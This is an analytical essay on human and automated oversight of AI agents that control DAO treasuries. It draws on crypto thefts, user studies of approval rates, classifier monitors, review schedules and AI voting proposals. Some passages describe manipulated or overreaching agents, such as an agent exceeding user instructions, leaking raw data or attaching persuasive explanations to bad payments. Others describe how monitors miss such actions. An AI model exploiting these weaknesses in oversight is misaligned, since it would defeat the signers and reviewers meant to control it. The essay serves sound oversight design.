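Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost $285 million in early April 2026. A five-person Security Council controlled the platform, and any two members could approve a change. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the thieves tricked two members into signing transactions that handed over administrative control.

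Transactions on Solana usually expire after about 90 seconds, but the network also lets people sign one and execute it much later. The two members' signatures therefore remained valid long after they signed. A signer who approves an AI agent's payment on Monday may learn something by Friday that would have changed the decision, so a gate should make approvals expire or let signers withdraw them.

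Drift also had no timelock on changes of administrator. Exponential.fi's *The Six-Month Con* argues that a delay of 24 or 48 hours would have given the community time to notice the transactions and cancel them. That argument is more convincing for Drift than for Bybit, because a change of administrator is unusual, while Bybit's transfer looked routine. As of 7 April, Drift had suspended deposits and withdrawals and had not announced a formal compensation programme.

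The two members either lacked information or failed to use it, depending on what they could have read before they signed. Either way, the low threshold helped the thieves, who had to deceive only two people. If a manipulated AI agent had held one of the keys, they would have had to deceive only one person.

Kelp DAO had even less protection. A single key protected the $292 million that thieves took, according to Runtime Verification (2026), a company that uses mathematical methods to check software. Kelp had passed an audit before the theft, and Radiant had passed several. A code audit can establish that a contract obeys whoever holds the keys, but that does not protect the money if one key is enough to take it. A DAO that gives an AI agent the only key to its account takes a similar risk.

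### Why these losses give no failure rate

Organisations usually publish incident reports when they lose money, not when a signer notices something odd and refuses a payment. Six reported losses could therefore mean that approvals failed to stop six bad transactions out of six, or six out of 600, which would be failure rates of 100% and 1%. The reports are also a poor guide to the size of losses, because a theft of $1.5 billion makes the news and an agent's mistaken payment of $80 probably does not.

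Victims also have reasons to stress how clever their attackers were. Radiant called its breach "highly sophisticated", which may well be true, but the description also makes the signers look less careless. Reports from security companies have the opposite bias, because showing that a loss was preventable helps these companies sell their services.

AI agents' errors may also be easier to catch than these thefts were. An agent that misreads an invoice has no reason to disguise the payment, so the signers would see the real amount and recipient. But they might have 400 payments a day to approve, whereas Zhou had one. A manipulated agent could also attach a persuasive explanation to a bad payment.

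A DAO could record every refusal and the reason for it, which would at least show that signers sometimes reject payments. It still would not know how many bad payments they had approved unnoticed. To measure the false approval rate, someone has to know in advance which items are wrong, as researchers do when they plant errors in an experiment.

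## Studies of people who approve or correct machine decisions

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before language models existed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) traces concern about such supervision to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the person left to supervise it loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people watch a reliable machine less closely and often accept its suggestions without looking for other evidence. The second tendency, called automation bias, could lead a signer to approve a payment because an agent proposed it.

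### How many planted errors people miss

Anthropic ran the largest recent experiment on its agent Claude Code, which writes and runs software and asks permission before risky steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a false approval rate of 86.4%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a disaster would have done them little harm. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check.

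The task closest to a signer's is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), where 80 unpaid volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the agent may send files, so only the file's history reveals the problem. Volunteers who saw a plain prompt approved 55% of the bad requests, and those who saw the most helpful display approved 24.2%.

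*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these extras, probably including some they were happy to have. Of 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

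Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 programmers to correct an agent's work rather than approve it. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

| Study | Reviewers | Bad items shown to each person | Share approved or left unfixed |
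|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One in a session of many prompts | 86.4% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 36 programmers | Two in six tasks, plus two visible failures | 60.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | Six in 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, every action | 34 people outside software | Seven in 18 | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 20 volunteers | Six in 12 | 24.2% |

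These rates are too far apart to give a single value of q. If signers erred independently, an all-human three-of-five gate would let through about 10% of bad payments at the lowest rate and 98% at the highest. If an agent held one of the five keys, the gate would let through 25% even at the lowest rate, which is no better than one person.

### When approving becomes a habit

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these figures don't measure how often users approve something they should have rejected. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to object when a question seems worth considering.

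Anthropic attributes part of the high approval rate to approval fatigue, where people who click "approve" over and over stop paying close attention. In its experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click from the start.

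Smaller studies also suggest that approval often doesn't reflect careful review. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before testing a new permission system. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so they are a poor basis for deciding what to permit in future. A DAO would make this mistake if it raised an agent's spending limit because its signers had never refused a payment.

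People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to rely less on approving each action beforehand and more on stepping in to stop the agent, although the data can't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

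People who carefully review an agent's finished work can still be careless about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so knowing about the danger is evidently not enough to prevent it. These are self-reports from people who chose to take part, but the same could plausibly happen in a DAO, where a signer might spend an hour on a grant proposal and then approve the payment without checking the address.

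### Skill and readiness to approve

A reviewer may approve a bad request because it looks like a good one, or because they need a great deal of evidence before they will refuse anything. Signal-detection theory, a statistical model of people looking for faint signals, separates these causes. Suppose that each request gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. For good requests, the impression varies around 0, and for bad requests around d′, in both cases following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses when the impression exceeds a threshold t. Then

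q = Φ(t − d′) and r = 1 − Φ(t),

where q is the false approval rate, r is the share of good requests refused, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A higher d′ means more skill, and a higher t means more readiness to approve.

Hossain and colleagues recorded both kinds of error, so their results give rough estimates of t and d′. Volunteers with the plain prompt refused 8.3% of good requests and approved 55% of bad ones, which implies t = 1.38 and d′ = 1.26. Those with the best display refused 14.2% and approved 24.2%, which implies t = 1.07 and d′ = 1.77. They were therefore both more skilled (higher d′) and more suspicious (lower t). If the volunteers with the plain prompt had been equally suspicious but no more skilled, they would still have approved 43% of the bad requests.

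Suppose people with the better display have to clear a queue, and their t rises from 1.07 to 1.77. They now refuse only 4% of good requests, so fewer people complain about delays. But they also approve half of the bad requests, even though they can tell good from bad as well as before. A DAO that judges its signers by their speed could cause this change without noticing, because delays become visible sooner than false approvals.

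Hurrying may also make people less skilled at catching errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. However, some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The model also explains why a sensible reviewer becomes more lenient when bad requests are rare. To keep the average cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should set

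t = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln[((1 − p)/p) × (R/A)],

where p is the share of requests that are bad, R is the cost of refusing a good one and A is the cost of approving a bad one. With d′ = 1.77 and equal costs, a reviewer who expects half of all requests to be bad should set t at 0.89 and will approve 19% of the bad ones. If only one request in 100 is bad, t rises to 3.48, and the same reviewer approves 96% of them.

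Equal costs are unrealistic for a treasury. If approving a bad payment costs the DAO 99 times as much as refusing a good one, t goes back to 0.89 even when bad payments are this rare. But signers have little reason to be that strict if they personally lose nothing when a bad payment passes and hear complaints whenever they hold up a good one.

Anthropic's experiment had the highest false approval rate in the table and the rarest bad item, but the tasks differ too much to prove that rarity was the cause. Results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest more directly that alertness fades quickly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people faced the second sequence, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

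### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveys about 40 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He says people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, having a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the supplier blame the reviewer when it causes harm. Green would require an agency to show in advance that its algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit that case for public review.

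The argument also applies to a DAO. Members might let an agent control the treasury because the proposal requires three of five signers to check every payment. If these checks stop half of the bad payments but reassure members enough to triple the agent's budget, members could lose more than they would have without the checks. After a loss, the agent's developer could point out that the signers approved the payment.

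*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 commercial agent systems, all of which relied on people to set limits or approve actions. It argues that people, for all their weaknesses, are the only available authority on whether an action matches what the user wants. That is a good reason to involve members and signers somewhere, but it does not show that approving every transaction is a good use of them. Green's demand for evidence beforehand is therefore still reasonable for a DAO, and several proposed improvements now have some evidence for or against them.

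### Asking less often

One proposal is to send people only the doubtful actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that each request uses up. In this model, sending more actions for review improves oversight at first and then worsens it, and an attacker can exhaust the reviewer with a flood of requests. Turan notes that these are modelling results and still need a study with people.

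For one group in Yan's experiment, a language model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and referred the other ten, including all seven extras. This group approved 46.1% of the extras, slightly more than the 40.3% approved by people who reviewed everything. Selective escalation saved work but did not make people better at refusing the extras. However, reviewing all 18 actions took less than two and a half minutes on average, so participants had little time to tire. A fair test for signers would need a queue that lasts for weeks.

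Another group set its own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the extras these rules referred to them. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, which weakens the comparison. The "never" rules blocked 31 extras without a further decision, while the "ask" rules only postponed the decision. A DAO's fixed list of permitted recipients works like a "never" rule for all other recipients.

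### Showing people more

Hossain and colleagues tested four displays. False approvals fell from 55% with a plain prompt to 43.3% when people could see the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when they could also see the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth display contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of what the action would do. It reduced false approvals to 24.2%, but after adjustment the estimated improvement over the third display was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence is therefore stronger for giving reviewers more facts than for arranging them well. Volunteers took 33 seconds with the fourth display, compared with 16 with the plain prompt.

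A clearer display can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work with 12 participants. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the researchers' earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This is a reason to show people who sign payments where the money will go before they read the agent's explanation.

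Warnings have modest effects. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. Participants noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases after a warning at the start, and in 25% when an alert interrupted them. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact difference is doubtful. Some people who missed the attack trusted the system more because it had warned them.

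### Adding an independent check

Software that can block actions on its own gets the best results. In Anthropic's experiment, a language model that classifies each action stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks where an agent's files come from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5%.

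Anthropic's figures also show that the testers added little to the classifier. Together they missed 10.4% of the commands, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, but only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, or 5%. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of those. This counts against Buterin's hope that people and models fail in different ways, although these testers were not careful reviewers.

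In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic says that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Its engineers hide the agent's own messages from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Other models may err in the opposite direction. In the experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a detailed claim to have verified everything led some models acting as overseers to demand more proof and reject sound work. A DAO that adds a model to its gate should therefore measure q and r for the model too.

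### What carries over to DAO signers

None of these experiments tested DAO signers reviewing an AI agent's transactions, so they do not provide a value of q for a real gate. They do show which features of the job are likely to matter.

Signers are often technically skilled, which should help when they examine code. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. But in the study by Li and colleagues, technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other people. The difference may be due to the task, because those participants were using an agent to get a job done and were not told to look for faults. Signers who see their role as keeping payments moving could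 also miss attacks, whatever their skill.

A signer can also leave a decision until the next day, which a developer who is mid-task rarely wants to do. Fatigue should matter less for a signer who reviews three payments a week than it did for Anthropic's testers, but that advantage would disappear at the 400 payments a day in the earlier workload example.

The effects of pay and anonymity are harder to judge. Hossain and colleagues' unpaid volunteers made far fewer false approvals than Anthropic's paid testers, but the two groups did different tasks. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who said they would allow AI less autonomy when they were responsible for the outcome. Anonymous signers whom nobody can hold responsible may be more lenient, but none of the studies in this section tested that.

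The small number of signers matters most if they find the same payments difficult. Difficulty varied widely between the programming tasks, with programmers fixing the hidden defect in 75% of attempts at one task and 8% at another. Suppose that each signer approves 5% of obvious bad payments and 55% of subtle ones, and that the two types are equally common. The average q is then 0.3, and the earlier formula gives a three-of-five gate an error rate of 16%. The actual rate would be about 30%, no better than a single signer's, because the signers tend to miss the same subtle payments.

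*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that organisations treat the quality of oversight as something they can test. A DAO's members could do this by agreeing to have someone plant bad payments, addressed to an account that the DAO controls, and tell the signers to expect them without saying when. If the signers stopped all 20 planted payments, they could still be missing as many as 14% of bad payments at the usual 95% confidence level, so the tests would have to continue. The tests might also keep signers alert, since bad payments would no longer be so rare. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

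## Scheduled reviews, and who votes on their results

Unlike planted payments, which test the signers, a scheduled review tests the agent over a whole period, so it could catch a series of grants that are each reasonable but together empty a fund. DAOs have little experience of reviewing AI agents, apart from cases such as Arbitrum's review of Event Horizon, a pool of AI voting agents. The nearest guide is DAOs' rules for people who hold power on members' behalf.

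### What reviewers examine

Payments are the easiest part to review because the blockchain records all of them. Reviewers can add them up by recipient, purpose and month, and compare the totals with the budget. It is harder to tell whether each payment was justified. If an agent has paid a software auditor $20,000, anyone can see the address, amount and time, but not whether the auditor delivered a report or whether the invoice was real.

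Votes also don't show the reasons behind them. *QOC DAO* (2025) lists this lack of transparency among the well-documented problems of DAOs, where people still cast most of the votes. An agent can keep better records than a person. For every vote and payment, a DAO can require it to save the material it read, its instructions (the prompt), the version of its language model and the reason it gave. If the agent publishes a hash of each record immediately, the operator can't rewrite the record before the review without anyone noticing.

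Reviewers need the material the agent was given as well as its stated reason, because a model can write a plausible reason for a choice that something else in its input caused. Even good records may not show what went wrong. At Moonwell, Claude was listed in the code history as a co-author of the faulty change, but Xia and colleagues note that Moonwell's official post-mortem did not attribute the root cause to AI-generated code. The 2025 edition of the survey by Shen and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that blockchain records enable "comprehensive accountability" for agents' actions and decisions.

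The review should also cover the operator's interests. Cong and colleagues, cited by Balietti and colleagues, found that people who managed DAO proposals traded on inside information and beat the market by 9.5%. An agent's operator could do the same if they know in advance what the agent will buy or how it will vote. Reviewers can compare the agent's actions with the operator's trades, but only from addresses they know the operator uses. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found only two that verify voters' identities.

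Someone independent has to do the review, because the operator wants a favourable report, and so do the signers, who approved many of the payments. An elected committee or an outside firm is a better choice, provided the operator neither selects nor pays it.

### Expiry or revocation

A mandate can end on a set date unless members renew it, or continue until they revoke it. DAOs already use both arrangements for people. Holders who delegate their votes can take them back at any time, but the delegation continues if they do nothing. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, two of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, elect seven-member councils for six-month terms.

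An open-ended mandate relies on somebody noticing a problem. Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022) found in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* that Uniswap's second-largest delegate had never voted, although a single address had delegated almost 12.8 million UNI to it. The token holder may have been content with this, or may have controlled both addresses, but the rules never required the holder to decide whether to continue the delegation.

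AI agents are at particular risk of neglect because they can keep running after their operators lose interest. Among 364 projects with both a token and public code, Shen and colleagues found 87 whose token was worth $1 million or less in total and whose code had not been updated in the previous 180 days. An abandoned agent with an open-ended mandate would keep its spending power until enough members voted to remove it.

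Suppose that 60% of votes on an agent's mandate reach quorum, and that members make the right decision in 80% of those. A bad agent with an open-ended mandate would keep it 52% of the time, because members can remove the agent only if they reach quorum and decide correctly. If the mandate expires unless members renew it, the bad agent would keep it only 12% of the time. A good agent would lose its mandate 52% of the time with an expiry date and 12% of the time without one. A DAO can bring back a good agent after a gap, but it may never recover money that a bad one spent. Expiry is therefore the better default for an agent that controls a treasury, while an agent that only summarises proposals could reasonably run until members revoke its mandate.

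The software also has to enforce the end date of an agent's mandate. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO elect their councils off-chain, so the outgoing council must remove itself from the multisig wallet and hand control to the new council. Pahari and colleagues contrast this with Arbitrum and Synthetix, where a smart contract transfers power after an on-chain election. The agent's mandate should likewise end without anyone's cooperation, through a permission policy that denies its transactions after the set date.

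Recovering money can be harder than cancelling a key. If the agent spends from the DAO's own account under an allowance, unspent money never leaves the treasury, but if the DAO has sent money to a wallet that the agent controls, someone has to send it back. The agent may also have made loans or investments that nobody can close in a day. The DAO can restrict an expired agent to transactions that return assets to the treasury, and name a committee to take over if the agent fails to make them.

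### What can go wrong between reviews

An agent that may spend $5,000 a day and faces a review every 90 days can misspend $450,000 before anyone looks. If it keeps spending while reviewers take two weeks to write their report, members take a week to vote and a timelock runs for two days, the total reaches $565,000. The DAO could start the review 23 days early to have a decision ready on day 90, but the review would then miss the final 23 days, when the agent could spend $115,000. Monthly reviews would reduce the $450,000 to $150,000 but require three times as many reports and votes.

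Reviewers who can't read every payment can check a random sample. If a share p of the agent's actions are bad, and reviewers wrongly approve a bad one with probability q, a sample of n actions reveals at least one problem with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − q))ⁿ.

If 1% of an agent's actions are bad and reviewers never miss one, a review of 50 actions has a 39% chance of finding at least one bad action. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of 299, or about 50 hours of work at ten minutes per action. If reviewers miss half of the bad actions they see, the chance with 50 actions falls to 22%, and reaching 95% takes a sample of 598. Finding nothing wrong in a sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence that bad actions are rare. Even with perfect reviewers, as many as 5.8% of the agent's actions could be bad at the usual 95% confidence level.

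Random sampling also gives a $100 payment the same chance of selection as a $5,000 one. Suppose the agent spent its $450,000 on 20 payments of $5,000 and 3,500 of $100. A random sample of 50 would miss all the large payments three times out of four, so reviewers should read all 20 and sample the rest.

### When the provider replaces the model

An agent usually uses its language model by sending text over the internet to a provider and specifying a model name. The provider can replace the model behind that name while the agent's address, keys and instructions stay the same. Xia and colleagues' formal description of an agent represents the model only by a reference, which may be opaque. If the provider replaces the model the day after a review, members will have renewed the agent's mandate based on the record of a model that no longer makes its decisions.

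Reviewers can easily miss a change during the review period too. Suppose the provider replaces the model ten days before the end of a 90-day period, and the new model gets 5% of its actions wrong while the old one made no mistakes. If the agent acts equally often every day, a random sample of 50 actions from the whole period will include about six by the new model and have a 24% chance of containing a mistake. If reviewers took all 50 from the last ten days, the chance would be 92%.

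They can do that only if they know when the model changed. A mandate should therefore require the operator to use a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one, and to report any change of model or prompt. Each change should trigger an early review or, at least, a rerun of some past decisions to see whether the answers differ. This still depends on the provider's honesty. A DAO that runs an open model on secure hardware can get a certificate showing which program ran, but not whether the program decides well. Xia and colleagues point out that people can formally verify a simple rule-based bot against its specification, but current proof systems can't do the same for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

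### Monitoring between reviews

Other software could watch the agent continuously. Shen and colleagues describe a monitoring agent that compares transactions with the proposals that members passed, alerts the community when they differ, and can trigger a prearranged response through a smart contract. An alert that led to a freeze within a day would limit the loss in the earlier example to about $5,000 instead of $450,000. But the monitor would help only with problems it can detect, and it would catch a payment to the wrong address more easily than a grant to a worthless project.

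False alarms also limit a monitor's usefulness. Suppose an agent makes 400 payments a day, of which one in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones but also flags 2% of the good ones. The monitor will raise about eight alarms a day, and only one in 23 will be real. People who have to respond may soon dismiss the alarms by habit, as they do with permission prompts.

This kind of monitoring was still only a design in September 2026, as far as Shen and colleagues could find. But their search covered only projects with tokens, which left out the 266 actively developed projects they counted with public code and no token. They also had no way to find private scripts that DAOs might be running.

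ERC-8004, a standard that went live on Ethereum in January 2026, provides some of the groundwork for reviews through public registries of agents' identities, feedback about them and checks of their work. By September, the identity registry had 530,266 entries. But anyone can create an entry, and Shen and colleagues saw patterns on some blockchains suggesting that people were registering agents in the hope of receiving free tokens. An operator whose agent failed a review could register it again under a new identity, so a DAO should keep a record of the operator as well as the agent.

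The monitor should not use the same provider's model as the agent, because one update could change both at once. Fixed rules on amounts and recipients avoid that problem.

### How many members vote

A review matters only if members act on it, and estimates of how many vote vary widely, partly because definitions of turnout differ. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) separates the share of token holders who vote, the share of delegates who vote, and the share of delegated tokens cast. In its data on Uniswap, ENS, the lending service Compound and the funding platform Gitcoin, the share of delegated tokens cast was usually the highest, because those with the most votes use them more often. The share of token holders who voted was particularly low.

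Fritsch and colleagues examined votes at Compound and Uniswap up to March 2022. On average, fewer than 10% of all tokens were used to vote, or about 15% of those in circulation, since only about two-thirds were circulating. Fewer than 100 delegates voted on each Uniswap proposal towards the end of that period, when 306,580 addresses held its token, UNI.

Measured turnout in the UNIfication vote of December 2025 depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The table compares the 125 million UNI cast in that vote with Uniswap's token figures for September 2025 from Pahari and colleagues.

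| Tokens counted | Amount of UNI | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens issued | 1,000 million | 12.5% |
| Tokens outside the treasury | 629 million | 19.9% |
| Tokens registered to vote through delegation | 192 million | 65.1% |

A turnout below 10% and one of 15 to 25% can therefore describe similar levels of activity. Other figures measure either participation or registration. Cong and colleagues report average participation of 6.3%, which Balietti and colleagues compare with 70 to 80% in corporations. Pahari and colleagues report that an average of 21% of tokens had registered to vote in the 36 DAOs that require registration, which is an upper limit on turnout. Two of the 36 register every token automatically, which raises the average, and the median is about 15%.

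*QOC DAO* cites a study that found that as few as 20 to 30% of token holders took part in critical votes. If "holders" means people or addresses, turnout in large DAOs such as Uniswap is far lower. The figure may describe smaller DAOs or be a share of tokens instead.

UNIfication was also an unusually important proposal. A routine vote to renew an agent's mandate would probably attract less interest, but at Uniswap it would need only 40 million UNI, about a fifth of the registered tokens, to reach quorum.

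Some holders who want to vote can't easily do so because centralised exchanges hold their tokens for them. Pahari and colleagues found that these exchanges held, on average, more than 10% of tokens, excluding those in treasuries and employees' locked accounts. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, a public outcry made it withdraw. The researchers propose letting exchanges divide their votes among customers, as stockbrokers can for shareholders.

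Frequent reviews could also use up members' attention. Tchuente (2026), in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, analysed 136 DAOs between 2020 and 2022, counting as active anyone who voted at least once in a quarter. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, a 10% increase in proposals went with roughly 11% more active voters, but above that it went with only 6% more. The median was seven proposals a quarter, so a DAO at the median that added separate renewal votes for three agents would pass the threshold. Tchuente does not claim that the extra proposals cause the change, since busy quarters may also be quarters with disputes. It would still be sensible to combine routine renewals into one vote and hold a separate vote on any agent with a poor report.

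### Who decides the result

A few voters usually have enough power to decide a vote, whatever the turnout. According to Fritsch and colleagues, in March 2022 eight delegates held a majority of the delegated votes at Compound, 11 at Uniswap and 18 at ENS. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025), a study of DAOs that run financial services, found that the largest voter cast 46% of the votes on average, though concentration declined gradually over the study period. Tchuente cites Appel and Grennan's finding that a very small number of entities effectively control many DAOs. In Tchuente's data, the three largest voters cast an average of 69.5% of the votes per quarter.

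Reviewers who find problems with an agent may therefore have to convince only a dozen delegates. But the agent's operator also has to win over only those delegates, and may be one of them. Balietti and colleagues report that in 7.54% of 872 DAOs, developers, administrators and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide the outcome by themselves.

In most votes, the concentration of voting power made no difference to the result. At Compound, large delegates voted differently from small ones on only six of 84 proposals, according to Fritsch and colleagues. At Uniswap they disagreed on one of ten, which 50.5% of the large delegates' votes supported, compared with 34.5% of the small delegates'. They agree this often partly because proposals are screened before the vote. Uniswap's must first pass two off-chain polls. A renewal vote held on a fixed date, whether or not the agent has much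 support, could divide members more often.

An operator might also try to influence the vote on renewing its own agent. A DAO can bar the operator's tokens, and any the agent holds for the treasury, from that vote. The treasury rule is worth writing down because Pahari and colleagues found that ENS had allowed treasury tokens to register to vote. An operator could still get around a ban by buying more tokens through another address. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs in which ten of the attackers bought voting power on the open market.

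Staking requires voters to lock up their tokens for a time, which makes this riskier for the buyer. None of the studied DAOs that use staking had suffered an attack of this kind. But many holders don't want to lock up their tokens for years, so they use intermediaries, which stake the tokens for them and keep the votes. One such company, Convex, controlled 53% of the voting power at Curve, a trading service.

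Delegation has a similar trade-off. *Unveiling the Impact of Delegated Voting on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* found that it increased participation and improved decisions. Participation rose more for complex, urgent or operational proposals, which is encouraging for votes on agents. In the long term, however, delegation concentrated power and reduced engagement among both new and active voters. Website design contributes to the concentration of power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes that Tally, a popular site for choosing delegates, lists those with the most voting power first by default. An AI agent with many delegations would therefore be easier to find than one with a better review but fewer delegations.

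### Occasional voters

Most members may still retain control even when turnout in a single vote is low. In Switzerland, average turnout is about 45%, but 80 to 90% of citizens vote at least once in four years, according to research that Ballandies and colleagues cite. If DAO members were similarly selective, they could ignore routine renewals and vote when a review found something alarming.

Pahari and colleagues recount that a malicious proposal to take the treasury of Indexed Finance, a DAO, nearly passed because few members were voting. A prominent member raised the alarm, and many others voted against it at the last minute.

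But a much smaller share of members seems to vote even occasionally in large DAOs than in Switzerland. The 84 Compound proposals that Fritsch and colleagues examined received 3,431 votes. Even if each vote had come from a different address, voters would make up less than 2% of the 188,198 addresses that held Compound's token. Participation was probably higher than that, because some of the other holders had delegated their tokens to people who did vote, and one person may own many addresses. It would still have to be many times higher to match the Swiss figure, which is why some designers would rather give each member a software agent that always votes.

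## Proposals for personal AI agents that vote for members

Vitalik Buterin published the best-known design of this kind on X on 21 February 2026. He thinks the main limit on DAOs and democracies is human attention, because there are thousands of decisions to make and most people lack the time or skill to be expert in even one of the fields involved, as Rodrigues reports in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (2026). He thinks delegation doesn't solve this because people have no influence once they have handed over their votes. He would give each person a language model that infers their preferences and votes for them, asking them only when it is unsure and the matter is important.

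Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes Buterin as calling "AI becomes the government" a dystopian idea that "leads to slop when AI is weak" and is "doom-maximizing" when AI is strong. In his design, each agent serves one person, who can overrule it.

However, few members of a single DAO face thousands of votes. The median DAO in Tchuente's data had seven proposals a quarter, which a member could read in 70 minutes at ten minutes each. An agent would be more useful to someone with tokens in 30 such DAOs, who would need 35 hours a quarter. It would also be more useful if DAOs began voting on many small questions because agents had made voting easy.

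### From a member's writing to a vote

An agent that votes for a member may have to weigh her conflicting interests. In 2026, House of Stake, through which holders of the NEAR blockchain's token vote, decided to end a rebate for developers. According to The Defiant's *NEAR Governance Votes to Scrap Developer Gas Rebate*, the owner of a smart contract received 30% of the fees from calls to it, and the network burned the other 70%. After the change, the network would burn all of the fees. A member who holds NEAR's token and also owns a busy contract may benefit as a holder when more tokens are burned, but she would lose income as a developer.

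A member's agent starts with her writings, her past conversations and any direct instructions. It may find that she once praised simple protocols and once complained about her costs. Neither remark is enough to tell how she would vote, so a direct instruction should outweigh anything the agent infers.

The agent then reads the proposal and works out how it would affect her. A summary that mentions only "simplification" would hide the lost income, so the agent needs the full text and probably the forum discussion. It estimates how likely she is to support the change and decides whether to ask her. If it asks, Buterin wants it to give her all the relevant context. She also needs enough time to reply, and she should choose in advance whether the agent abstains or votes on its best guess if she doesn't reply.

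After voting, the agent should tell the member what it did, why, and which of her statements it relied on. She can correct a misunderstanding for future votes, but she can change the current one only if voting is still open and the software allows it. The agent could instead announce its intended vote two days before casting it. This would give her time to veto it but, as is usual with veto windows, the vote would go ahead if she were too busy to respond.

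A member must be able to revoke the agent's voting power without help from the agent or its supplier. Revoking it stops the agent's future votes but does not undo a decision the DAO has already carried out.

### What the privacy tools protect

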